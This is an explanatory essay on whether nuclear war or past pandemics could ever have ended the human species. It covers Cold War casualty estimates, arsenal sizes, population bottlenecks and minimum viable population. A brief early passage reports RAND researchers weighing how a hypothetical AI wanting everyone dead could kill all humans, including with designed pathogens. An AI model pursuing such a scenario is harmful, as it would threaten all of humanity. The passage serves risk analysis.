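# Were nuclear war and past pandemics ever extinction-level threats?

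## What would make a hazard extinction-level?

Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have held them in large numbers since the 1950s. Infectious disease is older than the human species. Humanity has survived both so far. Some people see that record as a reason to be confident that humanity can manage dangerous technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). Others reply that the record proves little, because neither a nuclear war nor any past pandemic could have ended the species.

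In 2023, many leading technologists signed an open letter that set the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025, *Extinction of the human species*). Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with a long history in nuclear strategy, later worked with an engineer and a mathematician to consider whether an AI that wanted everyone dead could kill all humans. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they thought nuclear weapons would probably not do it, even if the AI launched every warhead in the world. They also noted that human societies had survived every natural plague, but they saw a plausible threat of extinction from a combination of pathogens designed for the purpose.

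### Extinction and lesser disasters

An extinction-level hazard is an event that, if it happened, would have a substantial chance of leaving no lasting human population. This definition does not depend on how likely the event is. A very large asteroid strike may be extinction-level even though it is extremely improbable, and an event that is both likely and horrifying may still be far too small to qualify.

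The threshold for a global catastrophe is much lower than for extinction. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, give the usual threshold as the death of at least 10 percent of the world's people within months to years, or about 800 million people today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed a far lower threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in losses, which ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins mention in a footnote to *Extinction of the human species*. The Second World War easily meets that threshold, though it killed only about 3 percent of the people then alive.

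Existential catastrophe has the least settled meaning of these terms. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, applied "existential risk" to anything that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A collapse of civilisation with no recovery would therefore qualify, even if people survived for a very long time afterwards. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever it does, so the catastrophe must be dying out early rather than extinction as such. The United States Congress chose a narrower meaning in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022), which defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction and puts serious worldwide harm to civilisation under "global catastrophic risk". Two people can therefore agree on everything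 a nuclear war would do but disagree about whether it is an existential risk, because they define the term differently.

Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, the write-up of a podcast interview, discusses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the 99 percent war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing everyone would also prevent future generations from existing.

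It is a large step in plain numbers too. The world has about 8 billion people, and 1 percent of 8 billion is 80 million, roughly the population of Germany. Each further nine in the death rate divides the survivors by ten. Vermeer's example in Scientific American was a pathogen that kills 99.99 percent of humanity, which would still leave more than 800,000 people. To bring the number down to 8,000, a hazard would have to kill 999,999 people out of every million. (How few could keep the species going is a separate problem; Vermeer's figure was a few thousand.)

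A death rate is also an average, so it doesn't show where the survivors are, which would greatly affect their prospects. Eighty million survivors could be one person in every hundred, scattered through wrecked cities with no harvest coming, or the whole population of a few countries that the disaster barely touched.

### Three questions that sound like one

"Was it ever a threat?" can mean three things: whether the arsenals and diseases that actually existed could have killed everyone, whether people could have built or bred ones that would have if they had tried, or whether informed people at the time thought everyone might die. The answers can differ, and in at least one case they clearly did.

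That case is the first atomic bomb. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, describes a 1942 seminar at Berkeley, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, where physicists considered whether an atomic explosion could start a self-sustaining fusion of nitrogen that would burn through the whole atmosphere. Their calculations, which some of them published in 1946, showed that this was virtually impossible. The bomb could not have ended the species, but Bostrom still lists it as the first human-made existential risk, because he holds that a risk exists for the people deciding as long as they cannot rule out the outcome, even if it later turns out that there was no chance of it. He calls this risk in the subjective sense, as distinct from objective risk.

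There is some evidence that people believed nuclear war would cause human extinction, but less than people often suppose. Bostrom repeats a report that John von Neumann, the mathematician who chaired the US Air Force's committee on strategic missiles, thought it "absolutely certain" that a nuclear war would come and that everyone would die in it. That remark is secondhand, and von Neumann died in 1957, when the arsenals were a fraction of their later size. Bostrom also cites President Kennedy's estimate, after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, that the odds of war had been "somewhere between one out of three and even". Kennedy was estimating only the chance of war, and did not address in that quotation whether anyone would survive it.

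In Scouras's history of these fears, people worried in the 1950s that fallout would poison the planet, in the 1970s that nuclear explosions would destroy the ozone layer, and from 1983 that smoke from burning cities would block the sun. Scouras suspects that some of those who spread these fears exaggerated them to help the case for disarmament, but allows that ignorance and worst-case thinking also played a part. Even if some people did exaggerate, the fears may have been reasonable when people first held them.

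Of the three questions, whether people could have made something worse is the hardest to answer from the record. Bostrom noted in 2002 that the world had about two thousand tons of plutonium, some ten times the amount in warheads, so larger arsenals were physically possible. He also pointed to Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report a more recent worry about "mirror bacteria", hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards them, arguing that they would probably evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

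Much of the apparent disagreement between Bostrom and Scouras comes from these different senses. Bostrom treats an all-out war between the superpowers as an existential risk, partly because nobody could be sure that it wasn't one and partly because civilisation might never recover. Scouras says flatly that nuclear war "is not an existential risk" and that some people would survive to repopulate the earth. These positions are mostly compatible, but they differ on how sure anyone can be, which depends on the weapons and their effects.

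### The arsenals

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). By January 2026 it had fallen 83 percent, to about 12,187, with most of the decline in the 1990s. Russia has about 5,420 of these warheads, the United States about 5,042, and China, the next largest holder, about 620.

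Not all of these warheads are ready for use. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm institute's annual survey, puts 9,745 in military stockpiles; the rest are retired and awaiting dismantlement. Of the stockpiled warheads, about 4,012 are on missiles or at bases with aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 are on high alert. The two organisations' totals agree, but this is weak confirmation because Kristensen and Korda work on both. Governments keep the exact numbers secret. The long decline may also be ending. Kristensen and colleagues find that the stockpiles available for use are growing again, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

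A full-scale exchange is a war in which the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia use most of their usable weapons. It would involve fewer explosions than their inventories suggest. To find how many American warheads would arrive, Scouras starts with the total arsenal and subtracts those in storage, those that an enemy's first strike would destroy, and those that would malfunction or fail to get through defences.

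The number of warheads is also a poor measure of their power, which varies substantially, as Our World in Data notes in *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026). A kiloton is the explosive energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT, and a megaton (Mt) is that of a million. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons, or 0.015 Mt, and many of today's weapons are around ten times as destructive as the two bombs dropped in 1945. North Korea's tests include two explosions of 10 to 20 kilotons and one of more than 150. Kristensen and colleagues object to comparing today's warhead totals with those of the 1950s because today's forces are far more capable.

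### How a war or a disease could kill that widely

The blast, heat and initial burst of radiation from a nuclear explosion kill people nearby within moments to weeks. Debris then falls as local fallout, which lands near and downwind of the explosion within about a day, and as finer global fallout, which spreads around the world over months and years. Burning cities may send enough soot into the stratosphere to dim the sun and cool the surface. This cooling, called nuclear winter, would kill mainly through failed harvests. Damage to the ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light.

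Social collapse could add to all of this. A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse, a surge that can damage electrical systems over a wide area, though estimates of its effect range from minor disturbances to the loss of a whole grid. Jehn and colleagues note that almost all infrastructure and industry depends on electricity, and that a long blackout would reduce food supplies through the loss of storage and transport and a shortage of fertiliser. People far from any target could starve from this alone.

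Researchers know most about the nuclear effects with the shortest range. Blast and ground shock are well understood because the United States ran more than a thousand nuclear tests and, as Scouras explains, the military wanted above all to predict damage to targets. Fire is less well understood, and fallout depends on weather and on how well people shelter. Nuclear winter and the electromagnetic pulse most need further work. Scouras concludes that researchers can at best estimate lower bounds on the harm. Yet in the same paper Scouras is certain that nuclear war could not end the species, a claim that requires an upper bound. Setting one would have to involve identifying people whom none of these effects would kill.

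Unlike nuclear weapons, disease spreads from person to person and doesn't have to be aimed at targets. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins write that to cause extinction, a natural pandemic would have to spread to nearly all humans and then either kill almost all of them or leave almost all of them infertile. They know of no credible work that shows a natural disease doing this. Infectious disease contributed to 3.7 percent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, but it was not necessarily the sole cause.

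Disease could also cause extinction less directly. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe two scenarios for the collapse of civilisation from the literature on biological risk. In the "wildfire" scenario, one or more fast-moving pathogens stop policing and the supply of food, water and power. In the "stealth" scenario, an agent with a long incubation period and no early symptoms reaches most of humanity before anyone reacts. The researchers who drew up these scenarios thought both were most likely to involve pathogens that humans had modified. An agent could also attack crops and cause starvation.

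### Reaching everyone, or ruining the survivors

To end the species, a hazard must reach everyone, or leave survivors too few or too badly placed to last. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg describe three ways a hazard could reach everyone. It can be everywhere that people could be, as a poison throughout the atmosphere would be. It can travel with people, as a virus does. Or some agent can hunt down the survivors. They dismiss a fourth possibility, that a disaster might catch everyone by chance, as too unlikely to consider. They add that a hazard that spares some people can still end the species slowly, by ruining the environment the survivors need or taking away an ability they cannot do without.

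They also split the probability of extinction into three factors:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the hazard causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe then causes human extinction. Whether nuclear war or plague was ever extinction-level depends mostly on e. Decades without a nuclear war provide evidence about c but almost none about e.

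In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' examples, nuclear war causes extinction only indirectly. In one, a false alarm starts a war, and nuclear winter leaves the earth unable to feed the survivors. In another, a conventional war turns nuclear, civilisation never recovers, and a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided wipes out humanity. This second path might take hundreds or thousands of years, and they consider the chance that civilisation would never recover an important open question. It is also hard to know how much the war would be to blame for an extinction a thousand years later.

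Their pandemic example involves terrorists and an engineered virus, and it passes the test directly because people carry the infection with them. To kill everyone, the virus would have to reach submarine crews, the occupants of disaster shelters and peoples who have almost no contact with the outside world. Vermeer's team also noted that, even with pathogens of nearly 100 percent lethality, their hypothetical AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves once they understood what was happening.

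## How few survivors could keep the species going?

A population can be too small to last even after the disaster that shrank it has ended. Conservation biologists, who face this problem with endangered animals, use the term "minimum viable population" for the smallest population with a chosen chance of lasting for a chosen time. Mark Shaffer, who introduced the idea in 1981, set the standard at a 99 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years but admitted that these figures were arbitrary (Flather, Hayward and colleagues, *Minimum viable populations*, 2011). Later researchers more often used a 95 percent chance of lasting 50 to 100 years.

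### Dangers to a small population

Some of the danger to a small group is bad luck. If a band's next generation consists of five children, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five are the same sex. With twenty children, the chance is about 1 in 500,000. Accidents, infertility and hard winters are also more dangerous to a small population because their effects are less likely to average out. Survivors also have to find partners. When animals are too thinly spread to meet, births can fall below deaths, and the population shrinks even if its members are healthy.

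The other dangers are genetic. Nearly everyone carries some harmful gene variants that do little damage unless a child inherits a copy from each parent. Relatives tend to carry the same ones, and in a small closed group everyone eventually becomes related, so more children get two copies. Biologists call the resulting loss of health and fertility inbreeding depression. A small group also loses genetic variation, which its descendants would need to adapt to a new disease or climate. Over many generations, mildly harmful mutations build up too, because chance outweighs the weak natural selection that would remove them from a large population. These problems make each other worse, because inbreeding reduces births and a smaller population becomes inbred faster.

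Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, give the standard formula for the loss of variation:

H(t) = H(0) × (1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

Here H(0) is the variation at the start and H(t) is what remains after t generations. Ne is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would lose variation as fast as the real one. Each person has two copies of every gene, so Ne people have 2Ne copies. The fraction 1/(2Ne) is the chance that two copies picked at random came from the same copy one generation earlier.

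A population with an effective size (Ne) of 50 loses 1 percent of its genetic variation each generation. After 20 generations, or roughly 500 years for humans, it has about 82 percent of its original variation left (0.99^20). With an Ne of 500, it has about 98 percent left (0.999^20).

Effective population size (Ne) is usually well below the headcount because some people have no children and others have many. Frankham and colleagues recommend assuming 10 to 20 percent of the headcount when there is no better estimate for a species. The human ratio may be higher, since family sizes vary less among people than among many animals.

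| Effective size (Ne) | Variation left after 20 generations | Headcount if Ne is 10 to 20 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82% | 250 to 500 |
| 100 | 90% | 500 to 1,000 |
| 500 | 98% | 2,500 to 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 5,000 to 10,000 |

### The 50/500 rule

The first and third rows of the table show the best-known thresholds in conservation genetics. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed that an Ne of 50 would prevent inbreeding depression in the short term and an Ne of 500 would preserve the ability to evolve indefinitely. The figure of 50, which Michael Soulé also proposed that year, came from the opinion of animal breeders and limited data on domestic and laboratory animals. Franklin derived 500 by estimating how large a population must be for new mutations to replace genetic variation as fast as chance removes it.

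Frankham and colleagues want to double both numbers. Inbreeding does more harm in the wild than on farms or in laboratories, and they calculate that five generations at an Ne of 50 would cut fitness (survival and reproduction combined) by 26 percent. In the usual model, inbreeding multiplies fitness by e^(−BF), where F is the level of inbreeding and B measures the load of harmful variants. Five generations at an Ne of 50 bring F to about 5 percent. Data on wild animals suggest a B of about 6, so fitness falls to e^(−0.3), or 74 percent of its original level.

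Frankham and his colleagues treat a 10 percent loss of fitness as tolerable, and calculate that staying within it requires an effective population size (Ne) of 142. They still recommend "at least 100", partly because the data are limited and partly because natural selection may remove some of the most harmful gene variants once inbreeding exposes them. Franklin disputed this doubling of the older minimum of 50, and a letter from Frankham's group, *50/500 rules need upward revision to 100/1000*, defended it.

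The dispute matters less for human extinction than for the conservation of rare species. A 26 percent loss of fitness would be a disaster for a rare bird that barely replaces itself. If human couples would otherwise raise four children to adulthood, the same loss would leave them with about three, and the population would still grow. Flather and colleagues also object that 50 and 500 are targets for keeping genetic diversity and have little direct connection with the risk of extinction. According to *Modelling breeding strategies against genetic defects in a vulnerable cattle breed*, hardly any livestock breeds reach an Ne of 1,000, and Swedish Mountain cattle have an Ne of around 130, though cattle have farmers to look after them.

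### Estimates in the thousands

Another approach is to simulate a population's births, deaths and bad years many times and find the starting size at which it nearly always lasts. *Minimum viable population size* (Traill, Bradshaw and Brook, 2007) collected three decades of published estimates for 212 species, most of them from models of this kind. It adjusted the estimates to a common standard of a 99 percent chance of lasting 40 generations (about 1,000 years for humans), with inbreeding and occasional catastrophes included. The median was 4,169 individuals across all species and 3,876 for mammals.

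Some of the same researchers later recommended 5,000 adults as a general minimum. In response, Flather and colleagues reexamined the data and found that estimates for a single species could differ widely even after the adjustment. Nine estimates for the grizzly bear ran from 395 to 44,259, and those for the mountain gorilla ran from 630 to 11,919. They also objected that a related analysis of 1,198 species included many populations already in decline from causes such as hunting and habitat loss. When they kept only the fairly stable populations, the median fell from 1,181 to 355.

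I think this criticism is right about any universal number, and Traill and colleagues had themselves written in 2007 that the minimum depends on context.

Flather's group still suspected that long-term survival takes several populations totalling thousands of individuals. Some of Traill's co-authors replied in *Minimum viable population size: not magic, but necessary* (2011) that ignoring such estimates because they are imperfect would be imprudent.

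Another reason for caution in applying these figures to people is that they describe animals whose numbers stay roughly the same because their habitat can hold no more. Human survivors on an almost empty planet might have room to grow, which would greatly reduce their loss of genetic variation. If 1,000 people with an Ne of only 100 stayed at that size, they would lose about 10 percent of their variation in 20 generations. If they grew by 1 percent a year and Ne grew with them, the formula gives a total loss of little more than 2 percent, however many generations passed.

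### Crews for a starship or Mars

People who plan space settlements have tried to work out the smallest group that could last without help. The anthropologist John Moore estimated 150 to 180 people for a voyage of many generations, while Cameron Smith estimated 14,000 to 44,000. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, simulated a 6,300-year voyage and arrived at a minimum of 98 people.

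Marin and Beluffi's simulated crew starts out unrelated and lives in a ship with room for 500. Each year the program allows or forbids births depending on how many people are aboard, and it bars mating between relatives. A disaster kills 30 percent of the crew in the year 2500. Voyages with 50 founders succeeded about half the time, and the failures came early, before the population had grown. With 98 founders, all 100 simulated voyages succeeded, though the true failure rate could still be a few percent. Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit because their model leaves out mutation, selection and genetic drift (random change in how common gene variants are).

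In one of their failed runs, even a crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years under a fixed rule of about two children per woman, with childbearing confined to the ages of 35 to 40. Some people are infertile or die young, so two children per woman is too few to maintain the population.

In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, Salotti (2020) ignored genetics and asked whether a group could get all its work done. The model compares the hours needed for food, energy, industry, building and social life with the hours people have. Larger groups need less work per person because they can share a building or a water system and can specialise. On Mars, a group needs 110 people to have enough hours for the work. Survivors on Earth would not have to produce breathable air, but unlike Salotti's settlers, they might not start out organised and with a plan. Salotti also warns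 that a small colony could fail through deadly fights or the loss of know-how, and the figure of 110 does not account for either risk.

### Near-extinctions in prehistory

Humans may have been reduced to a small population before. The best-known claim is that Toba, a volcano in Sumatra, erupted about 74,000 years ago, cooled the world for years and left only a few thousand people alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that more recent evidence makes a near-extinction unlikely. They cite Chad Yost and colleagues, who studied plant remains and charcoal from the bed of Lake Malawi in East Africa and found little sign of the expected cooling. At Pinnacle Point, on the South African coast, archaeologists found volcanic glass from Toba at a site where people kept living throughout the eruption.

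Genomes offer weaker evidence in the same direction. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* traces effective population sizes through the time of the eruption. Between about 120,000 and 30,000 years ago, the ancestors of the Khoisan of southern Africa declined only to 74 percent of their earlier peak, while those of Europeans and Asians fell to 9 and 8 percent. A worldwide crash should have hit all of them hard. But the method blurs sudden changes, so it could miss a short crash.

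Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, inferred a more extreme and much earlier population decline from the genomes of 3,154 living people. They estimated that human ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for about 117,000 years. Their method, FitCoal, counts how many genetic variants are rare and how many are common. Past population sizes affect these counts, so the program searches for the population history that fits them best.

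But many different histories can produce the same tally, as *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* also describes. In *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) tested this by constructing a history with only a mild decline, whose tally closely matched that of the supposed bottleneck. When they gave FitCoal the exact tally from the mild history, it inferred a sharp bottleneck that wasn't there. Two other methods, applied to genomes simulated from the same history, gave roughly correct results.

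Deng and colleagues also find it odd that Hu's team found the bottleneck in African populations but not in others, since the two groups separated less than 100,000 years ago and so had the same ancestors at the time of the proposed bottleneck. *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans* (Cousins and Durvasula, 2025) found that a model with the bottleneck fits the data worse than one without it. Hu and colleagues thought that a gap in the African and Eurasian fossil record matched their dates, but Chris Stringer was surprised not to see more of a gap everywhere if the effects were global (Natural History Museum, *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*).

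Hu's collaborators have since replied in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Hao, Shao and colleagues, 2026). They compared FitCoal with mushi, the program Deng's group used to construct the mild history, against a very large set of simulations. FitCoal estimated the expected tally faster and more accurately, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026). Better accuracy would help distinguish two histories that look nearly alike, but it does not by itself explain why the signal is missing outside Africa. The bottleneck remains possible but poorly supported. If it did happen, it would be strong evidence that a few thousand people, counting children, can last for a very long time.

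### Small groups that lasted

Better-documented cases involve even fewer people. In 1790 nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled on Pitcairn, an uninhabited Pacific island, with fewer than twenty Polynesian men and women. Within ten years murder, accident and illness had killed all but one of the men. The women and children survived, and by 1856 the population had grown to nearly 200, or by about 3 percent a year. The islanders had fertile land, tools from the ship and, after 1808, occasional visitors.

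Some animal populations have lasted thousands of years after falling to very small numbers. Rising seas cut off woolly mammoths on Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, about 10,000 years ago. Their DNA suggests that the population began with at most eight breeding animals, grew to 200 or 300 within twenty generations and then lasted some 6,000 years. The mammoths remained inbred and slowly accumulated mildly harmful mutations, but they seem to have died out suddenly, which suggests an outside cause such as disease or a change in the weather. Chan, Anderson and Hadly (2006) found in *Bayesian Estimation of the Timing and Severity of a Population Bottleneck* that a burrowing rodent in Patagonia fell from an effective size of about 95,000 females to fewer than 300. The rodent has since survived for at least 2,000 years with very little genetic diversity.

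These groups all survived, but small groups that died out early mostly left no record. The examples still show that a tiny, heavily inbred group can survive. A few thousand people living together on land they could farm would probably be enough to continue the species, and a few hundred might be. The RAND team's figure of a few thousand is therefore reasonable, if somewhat cautious.

### Why a headcount can mislead

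That estimate depends heavily on the survivors living together. If a disaster killed 999,999 people in every million at random, the 8,000 survivors would be almost twice Traill's median, but a city of a million would have one survivor, who might never meet another. The species would have a better chance with 500 survivors in a single valley.

The sex and age of the survivors matter as well. With unequal numbers of men and women, the effective size is at most about 4 × M × W / (M + W), where M and W are the numbers of each who could have children. A crew of 140 men and 10 women has an effective size of about 37, and having only ten women also limits how many children the group can have. Survivors past childbearing age might be invaluable as teachers but would have no more children.

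Survivors would also have to produce food. Most people in rich countries have never grown enough to live on, and a group with a year's supply of tinned food would have about a year to learn how, find seed and bring in a harvest. Farmers or foragers who already feed themselves without fuel or imported fertiliser could manage with far fewer people, provided their land still produced food.

If the cause of the decline persists, the starting number may hardly matter. The passenger pigeon went extinct even though North America had 3 to 5 billion of them in the 1800s. Flather and colleagues note that Australia's brush-tailed rock wallaby numbers in the tens of thousands or more but is steadily declining because of introduced predators and competitors, while the Puerto Rican parrot was increasing with only tens of mature birds.

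### How long recovery would take

Suppose that 1,000 people survive in one place and their number grows by 1 percent a year. To reach today's 8 billion, their number must grow 8-million-fold, which takes ln(8,000,000) / ln(1.01), or about 1,600 years (23 doublings of about 70 years each). Growing tenfold, to 10,000, would take about 230 years and bring them out of the most dangerous range.

Recovery time depends heavily on the growth rate. At 2 percent a year recovery would take about 800 years, and at 0.1 percent about 16,000. Before 1700 the world's population grew more slowly than 0.1 percent a year on average, though settler populations with plenty of land often grew much faster, as on Pitcairn. The number of survivors makes less difference than one might expect. Even 80 million people growing at 1 percent a year would need about 460 years to get back to 8 billion.

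## How many deaths did Cold War governments expect?

Even at the height of the Cold War, the world's nuclear arsenals could have flattened houses over no more than a few percent of the Earth's land. The blast and heat would still have killed an enormous number of people, because people live close together. From the late 1940s, governments tried to estimate how many would die.

### What blast and heat can reach

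A blast wave weakens as it spreads through an ever larger volume of air. A bomb with eight times the energy can fill eight times the volume at the same pressure, but this takes the blast only twice as far, over four times the area. The area a bomb destroys therefore grows roughly as its yield (its explosive energy) to the power 2/3:

A = 154 × Y^(2/3)

Here Y is the yield in megatons and A is the area, in square kilometres, where the blast destroys most houses. The 154 comes from a table in *Effects of Nuclear War on Health and Health Services* (1987), an expert report for the World Health Organization. A 1-Mt bomb that explodes 2,400 metres up destroys lightly built buildings out to 7 kilometres, and a circle of that radius covers 154 square kilometres.

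By this rule, a 10-Mt bomb destroys about 715 square kilometres, less than five times as much as a 1-Mt bomb. Ten 1-Mt bombs would destroy 1,540 square kilometres. If 10,000 1-Mt bombs fell and the areas they destroyed did not overlap, the total would be 1.54 million square kilometres, or about 1 percent of the Earth's land.

The real arsenals had more warheads, but most were smaller. In 1987, WHO estimated their total yield at about 15,000 Mt. There were then some 70,000 warheads, so the average yield was about 0.2 Mt. A warhead of that size would destroy about 55 square kilometres, so all of them together would destroy about 3.9 million square kilometres, or 2.6 percent of the world's land. A real war would destroy less, because many warheads would never arrive and many others would land on the same targets.

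Fire would reach further than blast. Many separate fires could merge into a "superfire" that kills even people in underground shelters. WHO estimated that a 1-Mt bomb has a lethal area of about 100 square kilometres from blast alone and 350 with a superfire. The lethal area is the area of a circle drawn so that as many people survive inside it as die outside it. Ten thousand such bombs would have a combined lethal area of 3.5 million square kilometres with superfires, still less than 3 percent of the Earth's land.

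But because people concentrate in cities, that small area can hold a large share of a country's population. Researchers at Princeton calculated the effects of exploding 100 bombs of 1 Mt over the most populated parts of the United States. Up to 66 million people, more than a quarter of the population, would die, although the lethal areas would add up to less than half a percent of the country even with superfires.

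Deaths do not keep rising at that rate, because the first bombs hit the most crowded places. A study of London, then a city of about 7 million, found that bombs totalling 5.35 Mt would kill 68 percent of Londoners and 10.35 Mt would kill 90 percent. Nearly doubling the attack would kill only a third more people and leave about 670,000 alive, though the study left out fires, starvation and disease.

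In *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, Ladish argues that 14,000 warheads could not destroy all the world's urban land even if each had a yield of 1 Mt. But Ladish mistakenly takes urban land to be 2 percent of the whole globe, including oceans. Two percent of the land alone is about 3 million square kilometres, not much more than the 2.2 million those warheads would cover. Ladish's better argument is that nuclear states threaten only one or a few countries at a time. Blast would spare most of Africa and South America, and, in every country, most of the people who live far from cities and bases.

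### The official estimates

American officials usually kept their estimates of deaths in a nuclear war top secret. The historian William Burr (2023), who has spent years getting such papers declassified, finds that many estimates from the 1950s to the 1970s are now public, but almost none from later years.

Expected deaths rose steeply once both sides had hydrogen bombs. In 1954, a committee of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for defence policy, expected a Soviet attack in 1957 to kill up to 9.6 million people in American industrial areas. In 1957, its successor, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, expected 46 to 85 million American deaths, according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014).

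Each year, the National Security Council's Net Evaluation Subcommittee imagined a war between the superpowers and estimated the losses on both sides. The scenario in its *1958 Report of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee* (1958) begins with a surprise attack at midnight in May 1961, when two bombs hidden in Soviet diplomatic buildings destroy Washington and New York. A total of 553 weapons with a combined yield of 2,186 Mt explode in or near the United States. They kill 12 million people at once and 50 million within a year, mainly because of radiation. American retaliation kills 114 million people in the Soviet Union within six months, and 215 million across the Soviet bloc and China.

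In Britain, a group of officials under William Strath studied an attack by ten 10 Mt hydrogen bombs, aimed mainly at cities. They expected 12 million deaths and 4 million serious injuries (Hall 2026, *A Threat of the Utmost Gravity to our Survival as a Nation*). Their 1955 report described this as the loss of "nearly one third of the population", which is right only if it includes the injured, since the dead alone would have been a little under a quarter.

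In 1960 the United States combined its armed services' nuclear plans into the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). The first version, SIOP-62, called for a single massive attack. In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, estimated that the full force would kill 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people and 104 million of China's 650 million. These figures come from Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). (It gives the Soviet share as 54 percent, but 108 million of 217 million is 50 percent.) If only the bombers on alert had attacked, about 80 million Soviet citizens would have died.

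Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was a consultant to the Defense Department at the time and saw higher figures. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (2009), he describes drafting a question that the White House sent to the Joint Chiefs in President Kennedy's name, asking how many people the plan would kill in the Soviet Union and China. The Joint Chiefs replied with a graph showing 275 million immediate deaths, rising to 325 million after six months. When Ellsberg asked about other countries, they added roughly 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe, perhaps 100 million in Western Europe, depending on the wind, and at least 100 million in neighbouring countries such as Finland, Afghanistan and Japan. The total was about 600 million, a fifth of the world's people, excluding deaths from Soviet retaliation.

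Nobody has found that document in the archives, although Burr notes that many Pentagon records from those years remain unprocessed. Ellsberg was a first-hand witness, but he wrote his account almost fifty years later. His figures also conflict with the Joint Chiefs' June estimate, which totals 212 million deaths for the Soviet Union and China. Counting deaths over a longer period cannot explain the whole gap, because Ellsberg's figure for immediate deaths alone is higher. The 600 million is credible as a rough total, especially since it includes countries that the June estimate mostly left out, but it rests on one person's account.

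Expected American deaths rose as the Soviet arsenal grew. Burr cites a 1967 government report estimating that a Soviet first strike could have killed 48 million Americans in 1964 and 91 million by 1968. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study for the US Senate, collected the government's estimates for an attack on a range of military and economic targets. In those estimates, 35 to 77 percent of Americans and 20 to 40 percent of Soviet citizens would die in the first 30 days. The Soviet percentages were lower because more of the population lived in the countryside, and because American weapons were smaller on average and produced less fallout.

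| Estimate | Attack | Dead | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strath report, 1955 | Ten 10-Mt bombs on Britain | 12 million | 24% of Britons |
| National Security Council, 1958 | Soviet surprise attack on the United States | 50 million within a year | 28% of Americans |
| National Security Council, 1958 | American retaliation | 215 million within six months | 55% of Soviet citizens; 23% of the whole bloc |
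| Joint Chiefs, June 1961 | Full SIOP-62 attack | 212 million | 50% of Soviet citizens; 16% of Chinese |
| Joint Chiefs, 1961, according to Ellsberg | American attack, with deaths in other countries | About 600 million | 20% of the world |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1979 | Large Soviet attack on the United States | 70 to 160 million in 30 days | 35 to 77% of Americans |
| WHO, 1987 | 100 bombs of 1 Mt on each superpower's cities | Up to 66 million Americans and 77 million Soviet citizens | About 27% of each |

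The last row describes an attack with only about 1 percent of the two arsenals. WHO's experts had also considered an all-out war in their first report, a few years earlier. They assumed that about 10,000 Mt would explode, some of it outside the superpowers and their allies, and expected more than a billion deaths and about as many injuries. That death toll is the highest of these estimates, roughly a quarter of the world's population at the time.

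### What the totals left out

The largest omission was usually fire. American planners calculated blast damage and treated any fire damage as a bonus. The Office of Technology Assessment explains that fire depends on the weather and on how people have built their houses, so a cautious planner who must be certain of destroying a target counts only the damage that is sure to happen. This makes sense for choosing how many bombs to send, but it underestimates deaths. There were exceptions, such as the 1958 study, which included fires that burned 5.7 percent of the United States.

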